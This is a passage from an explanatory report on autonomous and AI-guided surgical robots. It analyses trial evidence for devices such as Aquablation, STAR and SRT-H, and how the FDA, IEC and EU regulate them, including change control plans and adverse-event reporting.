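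| 2012 | 50 and 50 | Two tendon abrasions; operations 25 minutes longer |
| 2016 | 31 and 29 | Five complications, against two by hand; three robotic operations abandoned |
| 2019 | 975 and 990 | Operations 28 minutes longer |

The first two trials had seven injuries to bone or soft tissue among 82 patients operated on by robots. The review counts such injuries in only one study of a hand-held robot, which had one among 111 patients. These numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because the robots in the first two trials couldn't recognise a tendon.

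Surgeons also abandoned operations only when using robots that cut on their own. In one series they abandoned 22% of robotic knee replacements, nearly half of them after the robot had started milling. The reason is often mundane, such as the knee being outside the cutter's reach. At Liow's hospital in Singapore, surgeons abandoned 10% of the robotic operations. One of those patients was left with a badly placed shin implant and needed another operation 20 months later.

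In the Singapore trial, none of the robot's patients had a leg more than 3 degrees out of line, compared with 19% of the other patients. Yet Liow and colleagues report that most studies found no significant difference in how well the knees worked in the short and medium term. In their own trial, the robot's patients scored better on a few measures of general health, such as vitality. Legs within 3 degrees of straight have been linked to longer-lasting implants, so a benefit could appear after many years, when worn implants need replacing.

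The newest evidence on TSolution One is more limited. Nogalo and colleagues include a 2021 study of 115 patients, which had no manual surgery group for comparison. It recorded one complication definitely caused by the device, a metal tack left in a patient's thigh bone. With one event in 115 operations, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

### The WATER trial

An enlarged prostate can squeeze the urethra and make it hard to urinate. In the standard operation, transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), a surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and shaves tissue away with an electrically heated loop. In Aquablation, the AquaBeam robot instead removes tissue with a water jet, following the contour the surgeon has marked and avoiding the ducts that carry semen.

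*WATER* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2018) compared the robot with TURP in 181 men at 17 hospitals in four countries. A computer assigned 116 men to the robot and 65 to TURP. The men, the staff who assessed them afterwards and the independent committee that judged complications did not know which operation each man had had. This strong design matters because the robot's manufacturer, PROCEPT BioRobotics, supported the paper and several of the paper's researchers had financial ties to the company.

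The trial's margins allowed the robot to be up to 4.7 points worse on a 35-point symptom scale and to have a complication rate up to 10 percentage points higher.

| Result | Aquablation | TURP |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in symptoms after six months | 16.9 points | 15.1 points |
| Men with a counted complication within three months | 26% | 42% |
| Lasting sexual problems or incontinence | 7% | 25% |
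| Complications needing drugs, a transfusion or a further procedure | 20% | 23% |
| Time spent cutting | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Fall in haemoglobin, a sign of blood loss | 1.9 g/dL | 1.0 g/dL |
| Reduction in prostate size | 31% | 44% |

The symptom margin was generous. The researchers expected an improvement of about 16 points, so a device that delivered only 70% of that could in principle have passed. The complication margin turned out looser than planned, because the researchers expected 65% of TURP patients to have a complication and only 42% did. An increase of ten percentage points is a relative increase of 15% from a rate of 65%, but 24% from a rate of 42%.

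Neither margin affected the trial's result. The published results imply an interval for the symptom difference from about half a point worse to four points better. The interval for complications is from about 30 points fewer to one point fewer, so the robot would have passed with a margin of zero, which allowed the further conclusion that it was safer.

Nearly all of that advantage came from one side effect, the loss of normal ejaculation, which is common after TURP and was much less common with the robot. More serious complications were about equally common in both groups. Patients treated by the robot lost more blood, although only one needed a transfusion.

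*Five-year outcomes for Aquablation therapy compared to TURP* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2022) reports that the symptom relief lasted and that the robot's patients were 51% less likely to need further treatment, 6.0% against 12.3%. Those figures count both drugs and surgery. Six of the 116 robot patients had another operation, compared with one of the 65 TURP patients, while seven TURP patients but only one robot patient started drugs. A man who wants to avoid a second operation might therefore see the result as favouring TURP. The difference in drug use is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in repeat surgery could be. Even so, more repeat surgery would be unsurprising after an operation that removes less tissue.

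Aquablation still has the strongest case of the three. It relieved symptoms as well as an established operation and spared many men a lasting side effect, even though most of the hospitals had never used the robot before. The result applies to men like those in the trial, which excluded men who had prostates over 80 millilitres, took anticoagulants or had severe heart disease.

### Laser cataract surgery

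A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens. In the standard operation the surgeon makes small cuts in the cornea, opens the thin capsule around the lens by hand, breaks up the lens with ultrasound and puts a plastic one in its place. A femtosecond laser, which fires extremely short pulses, can make the cuts, open the capsule and divide the lens. The laser shapes and places the capsule opening more accurately than a surgeon does, and the surgeon needs less ultrasound afterwards.

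French researchers expected these gains to improve results. In *Femtosecond laser-assisted versus phacoemulsification cataract surgery (FEMCAT)* (2020), five university hospitals randomly assigned 907 patients to the laser or to standard surgery. Patients in the standard group had a sham laser procedure, so they couldn't tell which treatment they had received. An operation counted as a success only if there was no severe complication during surgery and, three months later, the patient had full corrected vision, a focus close to the one intended, and little change in astigmatism.

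By this strict definition, 41.1% of the laser operations and 43.6% of the standard ones succeeded. The difference was not significant, and the laser cost more. Cédric Schweitzer, who led the trial, said in *FEMTO vs PHACO* (O'hEineachain, 2020) that the laser was very safe but that its advantages brought patients no clinical benefit.

FEMCAT tested whether the laser was better, so its result doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good. The formula above, applied to FEMCAT's figures without accounting for patients who had both eyes treated, puts the laser's failure rate between about 3 points lower and 8 points higher. The laser would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points and failed one with a margin of 5.

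A British trial did set a margin in advance. Day, Burr and colleagues (2020), in *Femtosecond Laser-Assisted Cataract Surgery Versus Phacoemulsification Cataract Surgery (FACT)*, enrolled 785 patients and measured their distance vision without glasses. The margin was one line on the eye chart, or 0.1 on the chart's scale, chosen with input from patients and the public. The laser group did better by 0.01, with a confidence interval from 0.05 better to 0.03 worse, which is inside the margin. Twenty-one patients assigned to the laser didn't have it, which could have made the groups look more alike, but an analysis accounting for this gave almost the same result.

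The margin applied only to vision. Eleven of the laser operations (2.8%) and five of the standard ones (1.3%) had at least one complication, and in four cases the laser failed to finish opening the capsule. The interval for the difference runs from 0.5 percentage points fewer to 3.5 more with the laser, so the trial can't exclude a modest increase. But the standard group had two tears in the back of the capsule and the laser group had none. Day and colleagues also cite a British trial of 400 eyes in which the laser significantly reduced these tears. The laser may therefore prevent one uncommon injury, but the trials haven't found that patients see better.

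### Precision and patient benefit

All of these machines cut more consistently, or at least faster, than a surgeon does by hand, but only Aquablation clearly improved something patients notice. One reason may be that the harm happens outside the automated step. In FEMCAT, most complications in the laser group arose while the surgeon was breaking up and removing the lens with ultrasound, or after the operation, and a neater opening in the capsule could do little to prevent them. ROBODOC shaped the thigh bone well while the surrounding muscle was being damaged.

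Another reason is that surgeons don't always know the right target. *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* (2026) found clear evidence that robots can place hip implants more precisely, but 93% of its delegates agreed that robots do not significantly reduce dislocations. It explains that the safest position for an individual patient is still undefined and that dislocation has several causes. A robot that gets within half a degree of the planned angle can't help much if the plan is 5 degrees from the best angle for that patient.

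Some newer evidence is more favourable. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, cites a study of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% of robotic patients returned to hospital with a dislocation, compared with 0.39% of those treated without a robot. But matching can't remove every difference between the two groups. Most current hip robots also leave the cutting tool in the surgeon's hand and only restrict where it can go, so their results are weak evidence about a robot that mills by itself. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, which pooled randomised trials, found markedly more dislocations with robots that milled the thigh bone, and identified no randomised trials of newer hip robots.

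Aquablation succeeded on sexual function because its plan protects a structure whose damage patients feel. Where the robot cuts directly affects how the patient fares, and the trial measured both. For a new robot, accuracy in millimetres is reasonable to test first, since a machine that misses its target is unlikely to help anyone. But accuracy does not guarantee a good outcome. ROBODOC's hip patients had legs of nearly equal length, yet one in eight needed another operation.

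## AI-guided robots that operate on soft tissue

TSolution One can follow a plan made before the operation because the surgical team clamps the bone in place. Nobody can hold soft tissue that still. A bowel moves with every breath, stretches when an instrument pulls on it and may swell during the operation. Each cut changes the shape of the remaining tissue, and blood or smoke can hide it. A robot that relied only on a scan taken before the operation would soon be working in the wrong place, so a soft-tissue robot has to keep locating the tissue and adjusting its plan.

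Tumours are especially hard for autonomous robots to remove. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a whole tumour mass by itself, and one of them used rubber tumours and a silicone pad in place of tissue. None of the three dealt with keeping the tumour in view while the tissue deforms and the instruments block the view.

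### Stitching bowel: STAR

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sews two cut ends of bowel back together. If the stitches are uneven or too far apart, the joint can leak. In *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016), STAR's developers reported that it got better results than expert surgeons, both in pig tissue in the laboratory and in living pigs.

Strickland reports in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that researchers stepped in during about 40% of the STAR robot's trials, for example to hold the thread. Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher at the University of Washington, noted that people had also placed the fluorescent tags that STAR used to find the tissue. He added that surgeons often join bowel with staplers, which take seconds. Many patients therefore wouldn't have the hand stitching that STAR was compared with.

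In the 2016 experiments, the bowel lay outside the body, where the team could keep it steady. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues moved the operation inside the abdomen, working through small cuts. A camera follows fluorescent markers on the bowel, and a neural network uses their movement to detect when the animal is between breaths. STAR then scans the surface and generates two stitching plans, and a human operator picks one. After each stitch the robot scans again, and if the tissue has shifted by more than 3 millimetres, it signals that a new plan is needed. When a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool's position and the robot repeats the stitch.

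The researchers first compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing.

| Result | STAR | Surgeons, keyhole surgery by hand | Surgeons using a da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Average gap between stitches | 3.05 mm | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm |
| Variation in the gap, relative to the average | 26% | 45% | 41% |
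| Variation in the gap, in millimetres | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Time to finish | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

STAR made fewer false starts, but whether it was more consistent than surgeons using a da Vinci depends on the measure. Saeidi and colleagues divide the variation in stitch spacing by the average spacing, which favours STAR because its stitches were further apart. The surgeons' spacing varied less in millimetres. A surgeon who misses tries again unaided, whereas STAR needed a person to correct it.

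The researchers then used STAR on four live pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth by hand for comparison. All five survived the week of follow-up. STAR placed 66% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt and the surgeon 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. STAR took 62 minutes on average and the surgeon took 26.

After a week, the researchers tested how much pressure each joint could hold, stopping at 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's joint and two of the STAR robot's joints reached that limit. The robot's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12, a fifth of the limit or less. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on leak-free joints, but that is hard to reconcile with those two results. The study also tested only one joint made by a surgeon, which is too few for a comparison.

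STAR missed 17% of its stitches on artificial bowel and 34% in live pigs, even though the operator had extra duties in the pigs, such as approving each firing of the needle. This is a rare measurement of how much harder it is to operate on a living body. In the pigs, some bowel swelled until it no longer fitted in the tool's jaw, gas leaked from the abdomen, the tool bent, and the flexible skin let the bowel move more than expected.

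### Clipping and cutting: SRT-H

Engineers wrote most of STAR's procedure by hand. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a robot to imitate people. Their system controls a da Vinci surgical robot and does the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal, closing the gallbladder's duct and artery with clips and cutting between them.

The training data, described in *ImitateCholec*, consist of more than 18,000 short recordings of people doing these steps with the robot on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. In some of them, the person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

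SRT-H has two models. Every three seconds, a planning model takes the five latest camera images and produces a short instruction in words, for example to place the second clip on the left tube. If it predicts that something has gone wrong, it issues a correction instead, for example to move the right arm to the right. An action model turns the instruction and the images into about two seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner chose the right next step 97% of the time, but the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction doesn't necessarily cause serious harm, because the planner tries again three seconds later.

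The researchers tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 steps on each in about five minutes, according to Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* (2025). ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that it corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. That title overstates the result, because SRT-H did only part of the operation, and people loaded the clips and changed the instruments.

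An expert surgeon did the same steps. The robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but it was nearly 41% slower. The researchers altered the instruments so they wouldn't clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same organs. The comparison therefore measured movement and couldn't have found a difference in injuries.

Eight successes out of eight rule out only a failure rate above about 31%. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), more steps make a low failure rate harder to achieve, because each one is another chance to fail. A robot that failed at one step in 100 would fail in about 16% of operations, but would still have a 25% chance of completing eight without a failure. To fail in only 0.2% of operations, about the rate at which surgeons injure the bile duct in keyhole gallbladder removal, the robot could fail at no more than one step in roughly 8,500.

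SRT-H can repeat a missed grasp, but it can't undo a cut. The dangerous mistake in this operation is to confuse the main bile duct with the gallbladder's duct. Surgeons guard against it mostly before they place any clips, by clearing away tissue until they can see what they are about to cut. SRT-H's test didn't include this step.

The organs also didn't bleed or move with breathing. The robot still worked when the researchers added red dye that looked like blood, which is a useful check on its vision. But dye on an organ is much easier to deal with than an artery that keeps bleeding.

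Some of the same researchers have since tested such models on unfamiliar anatomy. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained only on artificial organs can do well on those but fail when the tissue looks different. Adding surgical videos to the training data substantially improved results on real pig tissue. The tests included gallbladders whose duct and artery were in swapped positions or still partly covered, which are closer to the cases that worry surgeons.

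### Live animals

The best-documented test of a learned surgical robot in live animals is an appendix operation in rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached motion sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 attempts at the procedure in four live rabbits. They trained a model on the recordings, then let it control two robot arms in four other rabbits on a single day.

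In each animal the surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. The robot then had to grasp the appendix, lift it, move the second instrument into place and cut with an electric current. It did so in three of the four rabbits, in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before the model could act, so the surgeon operated by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up with no visible abnormality.

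The surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot when each phase began. The researchers had built a model to recognise the phases from video. It worked on the training videos, but during the operations its output matched the surgeon's key presses only 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four phases. Yee and colleagues claim only shared autonomy for the system.

The failure on the fourth rabbit should count against the robot, as the abandoned hip operations should have counted against ROBODOC. With one failure in four rabbits, the true failure rate could be as high as 75%. The arm controller caused the failure and is probably easier to fix than the model, but a patient would still have needed a surgeon ready to take over.

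Yee and colleagues also found that training first on 533 recordings from dead rabbits helped only when recordings from live rabbits were scarce. They conclude that a model for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. SRT-H learned only from dead organs, so it would probably need new training data before it could operate on a living animal.

In simulation, the researchers also varied how much of the model's vision system they retrained. The versions that copied the surgeon's movements most closely were the most dangerous, so a developer who picked the most accurate model on recorded data would have picked the worst one. As the copying error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, the share of runs in which an instrument strained too far from its entry point in the abdominal wall rose from 6% to 69%.

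Quast reports in *No Hands on Deck* that Shanghai MicroPort MedBot said its Toumai robot removed a live pig's gallbladder without human intervention in December 2025. The AI model controlling it had learned from 23,000 recorded operations. The robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and adjusted itself to finish the rest. No peer-reviewed paper had appeared by early 2026, so outsiders couldn't check what went wrong in the other 12%, how much people helped or how the pig fared afterwards. If the report is accurate, this is the closest a robot has come to doing a whole soft-tissue operation, though only on one pig.

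Other teams have automated narrower jobs. Quast also describes ARISE, a robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that injects drugs into the retina and its veins. All its injections succeeded, in eyes from dead pigs and in live animals, and its positioning errors were 80% smaller than those of injections by hand. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a robot steered the camera while surgeons performed complete kidney removals in live pigs, and it kept the view steadier than human assistants did. When blood or smoke covered the view, its software sometimes misidentified the phase of the operation. This error does little harm when the robot only holds a camera, but it could make a robot with a blade cut at the wrong moment.

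### Ten cataract patients

In October 2025, Horizon Surgical Systems announced that surgeons had used its Polaris robot to remove cataracts from ten people with no adverse events, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025). The surgeon sits at a console and moves the instruments inside the eye, while software analyses live images to identify the tissues and guide the arms.

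The surgeon, Uday Devgan, fully controlled the robot in five of the ten operations, so those five are evidence about a teleoperated surgical robot. In the other five, he controlled some parts and only supervised others (Krader, in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*). He aptly compares the supervised parts to a Tesla on Autopilot.

Ten operations without an adverse event rule out only an adverse event rate above about 26%, and the five partly supervised ones rule out only a rate above about 45%. In the British FACT trial, 1.3% of standard cataract operations had a complication, so a surgeon would have a nearly 90% chance of completing ten without one. The robot trial achieved its purpose, which was to show that the robot can complete the operation in a person.

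By June 2026 Horizon had added a second arm that works inside the eye and improved the AI. Those changes may well make the robot safer, but the October patients were treated with an older version. Horizon plans more clinical studies before it seeks approval.

### What a trial against surgeons would take

The table puts the recent experiments together. The last column gives the highest failure rate that each record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence.

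| Robot | Operated on | What people did | Record | Plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRT-H | Organs from dead pigs | Loaded clips and changed tools | 8 of 8 completed | Up to 31% |
| Rabbit appendix robot | Live rabbits | Placed the instruments and chose each phase | 3 of 4 completed | Up to 75% |
| Toumai | One live pig | Nothing, according to reports | 1 of 1 completed | Up to 95% |
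| Polaris | Patients | Controlled five operations and parts of five more | 10 of 10 without an adverse event | Up to 26% |

Most of these studies measured whether the robot finished and how precisely it moved. Patients care whether they bleed, leak, get infected, need another operation or die, often weeks after surgery. The survival of healthy rabbits for a week is only limited evidence about those outcomes. STAR finished all four of its joints, but two were weak when its developers tested them a week later.

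Human surgeons set a high standard for gallbladder removal, even when they are new to operating with a robot. *Robotic cholecystectomy during surgical training* reports on 441 consecutive patients whose surgeons and trainees were new to the robot and worked under senior supervision. Nobody was injured during the operation, and six patients (1.4%) had complications afterwards. With only 441 patients, the true injury rate could still be 0.7%, more than three times the usual rate of bile duct injury in keyhole surgery.

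An autonomous robot would have to come close to such results in a randomised trial. If the robot and surgeons both had a true complication rate of 1.4%, a trial with a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point would need about 2,200 patients per group for the robot to have an 80% chance of passing. That margin would still allow the robot to cause 70% more complications than surgeons. A trial of bile duct injuries alone, with a margin that let the rate double from 0.2% to 0.4%, would need about 7,800 patients per group.

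A trial's comparison group matters as much as its size. Patients in the surgeons' group should have the operation they would normally get, which is usually keyhole surgery by hand for gallbladder removal and often stapling for joining bowel. The trial would also have to include patients with difficult anatomy, because the robot is most likely to make mistakes in these patients.

Even if the trial counts the operations that the supervising surgeon took over, a low complication rate may be due to an alert surgeon rather than a safe robot. Waymo simulated what its cars would have done without their test drivers, but surgical researchers can't yet do the same with much confidence because simulators don't reproduce soft tissue reliably. Yee and colleagues used their simulator only to choose between designs.

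A trial of several thousand patients would take years, and developers change their robots every few months. If a company kept updating the software during the trial, the results would mix several versions. Freezing the software seems better for a first trial, even though the good evidence it produced would be about an outdated robot. The company would then have to argue that each later version was no worse, which is as hard for a retrained surgical model as for a retrained driving model.

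## How medical device regulators judge autonomous surgical systems

A trial would need thousands of patients to show how safe an autonomous gallbladder robot is compared with surgeons, but no US law requires the developer to run one. The evidence the FDA asks for depends on how risky a device is and whether something similar is already on sale. Most makers of surgical robots have reached the US market by showing that their machine resembles an earlier one.

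### The three US routes

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) puts surgical robots in Class II. The table shows the main routes to market, as outlined in Agler's slide presentation for the FDA, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026).

| Route | Type of device | What the maker must show | What the FDA compares it with |
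|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly Class II, similar to a device already on sale | Substantial equivalence, meaning it is as safe and effective as the earlier device | The earlier device, called the predicate |
| De Novo | A new type with low or moderate risk | That general rules, plus any special ones for this type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Nothing fixed; the FDA weighs benefits against risks |
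| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | Nothing fixed, though trials often include an existing treatment |

None of these routes requires a robot to be safer than a surgeon. The UN's rules for driverless vehicles use a competent and careful human driver as the standard, but US device law has no equivalent standard based on surgeons. A PMA applicant may well run a trial comparing its robot with ordinary surgery because that is persuasive evidence, but a 510(k) applicant may never need to.

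This approach makes sense for a tool such as a new clamp, which doesn't have to outperform surgeons because a surgeon will be holding it. The approach also lets the FDA accept a device that is worse in one respect and better in another, such as Aquablation, which caused more bleeding than standard prostate surgery but fewer lasting sexual problems. It fits less well when the machine does the surgeon's work, because the patient's alternative is then a surgeon.

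The 510(k) route has another weakness, which researchers call predicate creep. Each device has to match only the one before it, so small changes can add up. Suppose a robot has a 5% complication rate, and each new model's rate is a tenth higher than its predicate's. The fifth successor would have a rate of about 8%. A trial would need about 31,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the first increase, from 5% to 5.5%, so probably nobody would notice it before the device went on sale.

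### The robots the FDA has cleared

For their review, Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 database records, identified 49 surgical robots and classified them by autonomy. The table combines their results by level.

| Level of autonomy | Robots | 510(k) | De Novo | With clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the surgeon directs every movement | 42 (86%) | 38 | 4 | 13 (31%) |
| 2: the robot performs a preset action | 4 (8%) | 3 | 1 | 3 (75%) |
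| 3: the robot draws up and executes a plan | 3 (6%) | 3 | 0 | 3 (100%) |

The three most autonomous robots, all at Level 3, were cleared through 510(k), while four of the five De Novo robots were at Level 1. The route therefore depended on whether the maker could point to a similar device, not on how much the robot did by itself. All three Level 3 robots did have clinical data, though, which is more than the reputation of 510(k) suggests. The review covers only Class II robots, so it leaves out devices such as LASIK lasers, which reshape the cornea in a programmed pattern and went through premarket approval.

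Lee and colleagues conclude that the classification of surgical robots has not kept pace with their autonomy. They trace the problem to 1993, when the FDA cleared AESOP, the first surgical robot, as a Class II device, setting a precedent for later ones. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that the surgeon continuously controls them. That description fits TSolution One poorly, because the robot mills bone while the surgeon watches.

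Software can also be hard to trace in the records. Two of the 49 robots had machine learning features in their FDA submissions. Makers advertised such features for another three, but the FDA's summaries of those devices didn't mention them.

### Aquablation's route

PROCEPT BioRobotics, the maker of the AquaBeam robot, used the De Novo route because the robot had no suitable predicate. No machine on sale removed prostate tissue with a robotically guided water jet. The FDA granted the request in 2017.

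The WATER trial randomly assigned men to the robot or to standard surgery, which is a stronger comparison than De Novo requires. But the FDA decided about five years before the trial's five-year results came out, so nobody yet knew how many men would need another operation. Regulators often face this problem, because waiting for long-term results would keep a useful device from patients for years.

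The decision also changed the test for later machines. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate, so the maker of a similar water-jet robot can compare its robot with AquaBeam instead of with standard surgery. PROCEPT did this in 2024, within seven years of the decision, with its next model, HYDROS, which uses AI to help plan the treatment.

### Whether autonomy should change the route

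Khanna and colleagues argue that robots with more autonomy should potentially be in Class III, with a clear path to trials that measure patient outcomes. Lee and colleagues warn that this would cost more and take longer, which could shut out small companies and neglect specialties with small markets. Both concerns are reasonable, but autonomy level alone is a poor basis for choosing the regulatory route, because the harm a wrong decision could do matters at least as much as whether the surgeon or the robot makes it. One of the three Level 3 robots harvests hair follicles for transplants, while a Level 1 robot may operate near major arteries.

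The FDA may already be moving in this direction. Agler warned developers that adding autonomy could turn a Class II device into one that needs premarket approval. The same presentation described Moon Surgical's Maestro as an example of limited autonomy. Maestro recognises the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera to keep them in view. If it moves the camera wrongly, the surgeon's view suffers, but the surgeon can see the error and correct it.

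In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on submissions for surgical robots. Its topics include software, clinical data, training, and delays between the surgeon's hand and the instrument (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups have asked for changes, including limits on the cybersecurity requirements and answers to questions about animal tests and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*.

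The FDA scheduled a public workshop for December 2 and 3 on robots that act autonomously or that a surgeon operates remotely. *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop's purpose as exchanging ideas that could help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. The agency has therefore not yet settled how to judge these robots.

### What the IEC and the EU add

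The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, describes autonomy more precisely than a single level can. In its 2017 guidance, which Nagy and Haidegger summarise, it asks who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. The answers for four robots are roughly as follows.

| Function | da Vinci | AquaBeam | STAR (bowel stitching) | SRT-H (gallbladder clipping) |
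|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate options | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| Select one | Surgeon | Surgeon | Human operator | Robot |
| Execute it | Surgeon, through the robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Monitor the result | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot and operator | Robot |

This description avoids the argument over whether AquaBeam is at Level 2 or Level 3. It also helps a regulator identify what to check. For AquaBeam, the main questions are whether the water jet follows the surgeon's contour and whether the surgeon can stop it. For SRT-H, a regulator would also need evidence about the robot's choices. Lee and colleagues object that the IEC's guidance covers only technical measures and neglects how people and robots work together. Because it is guidance, it also doesn't set a pass mark.

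In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies check surgical robots before sale under the Medical Device Regulation. The maker must show that the benefits make the risks acceptable, given the current state of the art. Its clinical evaluation must also consider other available treatments. For a gallbladder robot, that means keyhole surgery by a surgeon, so the EU rules involve a more direct comparison with surgeons than a 510(k) does. But the rules set no margin for that comparison, and two notified bodies could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

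The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for makers of AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to check the device. They must manage the quality of their training data, keep automatic logs and design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it. These duties had not begun to apply to medical devices by late 2026. The logs could be the most useful part for comparing robots with surgeons if regulators also had matching data on surgeons, such as operating-room video.

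### Approving software updates in advance

A US maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to file a new submission. That is awkward for an AI model that developers retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the maker files with the original submission. The plan has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the maker intends to make
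2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it
3. an assessment of the risks and benefits of the changes

If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates covered by it without a new submission. A change outside the plan, such as using a gallbladder robot to remove an appendix, still needs one.

The plan's value depends on how strict its test is. Suppose a model mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's duct in 1% of images, and the plan allows any new version that makes no more than five such mistakes in 500 new images. A version that made this mistake twice as often would pass about 6.5% of the time. If the company retrained that version ten times without improving it, and used new images for each test, the chance of at least one pass would be nearly 50%. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test harder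 after each failure. Image tests also can't show how a robot moves its instruments, so a plan for a robot that cuts would need physical tests too.

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finalise it by autumn 2027, along with the guidance on surgical robots.

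In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper proposes no change in policy, and its risk scale runs from software that only informs a clinician to software that acts fully autonomously. The paper suggests that monitoring a device after sale might make up for some uncertainty before sale. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that existing guidance already allows a version of this trade, but in the blog's experience the FDA has been reluctant to make it.

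Replacing evidence gathered before sale with monitoring after sale has some appeal for surgical robots, because rare failures will mostly show up after sale. A fault that killed one patient in 100,000 would have about a 1% chance of causing a death in a trial of 1,000 robotic operations. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* cites more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025, and at that volume the same fault would kill about 31 people a year. But monitoring can replace the earlier evidence only if the reports are good, and there are strong reasons to doubt that they are.

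### Reports of harm from AI-enabled devices

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reprints a February 2026 Reuters investigation of the TruDi Navigation System, which tells surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The system is not a robot, but in 2021 the company Acclarent announced that TruDi's software would use machine learning.

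TruDi had been on the market for about three years before that, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These described at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, including two who had strokes after damage to a major artery. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

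The number of reports rose from under three a year to about 25. The increase justifies an investigation but doesn't establish that the AI caused the harm. Without the number of operations, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from wider use, though use would have had to grow about ninefold to explain all of it. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to file reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident.

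Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The company is right about what these reports can prove, but its claim about causal evidence would be more convincing if it published how often TruDi gave a wrong position before and after the change.

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, most of which have nothing to do with surgery. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Even a report that attributes a problem to an algorithm can be wrong. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and said the device had missed only one. Outsiders can't check this, because the company didn't fully explain each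 case.

Recalls are firmer evidence than reports, since a company or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that some faults in AI devices could have been found before sale, though makers may also find software faults sooner because software is easier to check and correct.

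Reports can also be missing. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found adverse events were undercounted by at least 12,000 because the FDA had let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate or late information. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe.

The FDA now has fewer people to follow up on these signals. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 scientists in the agency's main AI testing unit were laid off or left in early 2025. The health department says the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

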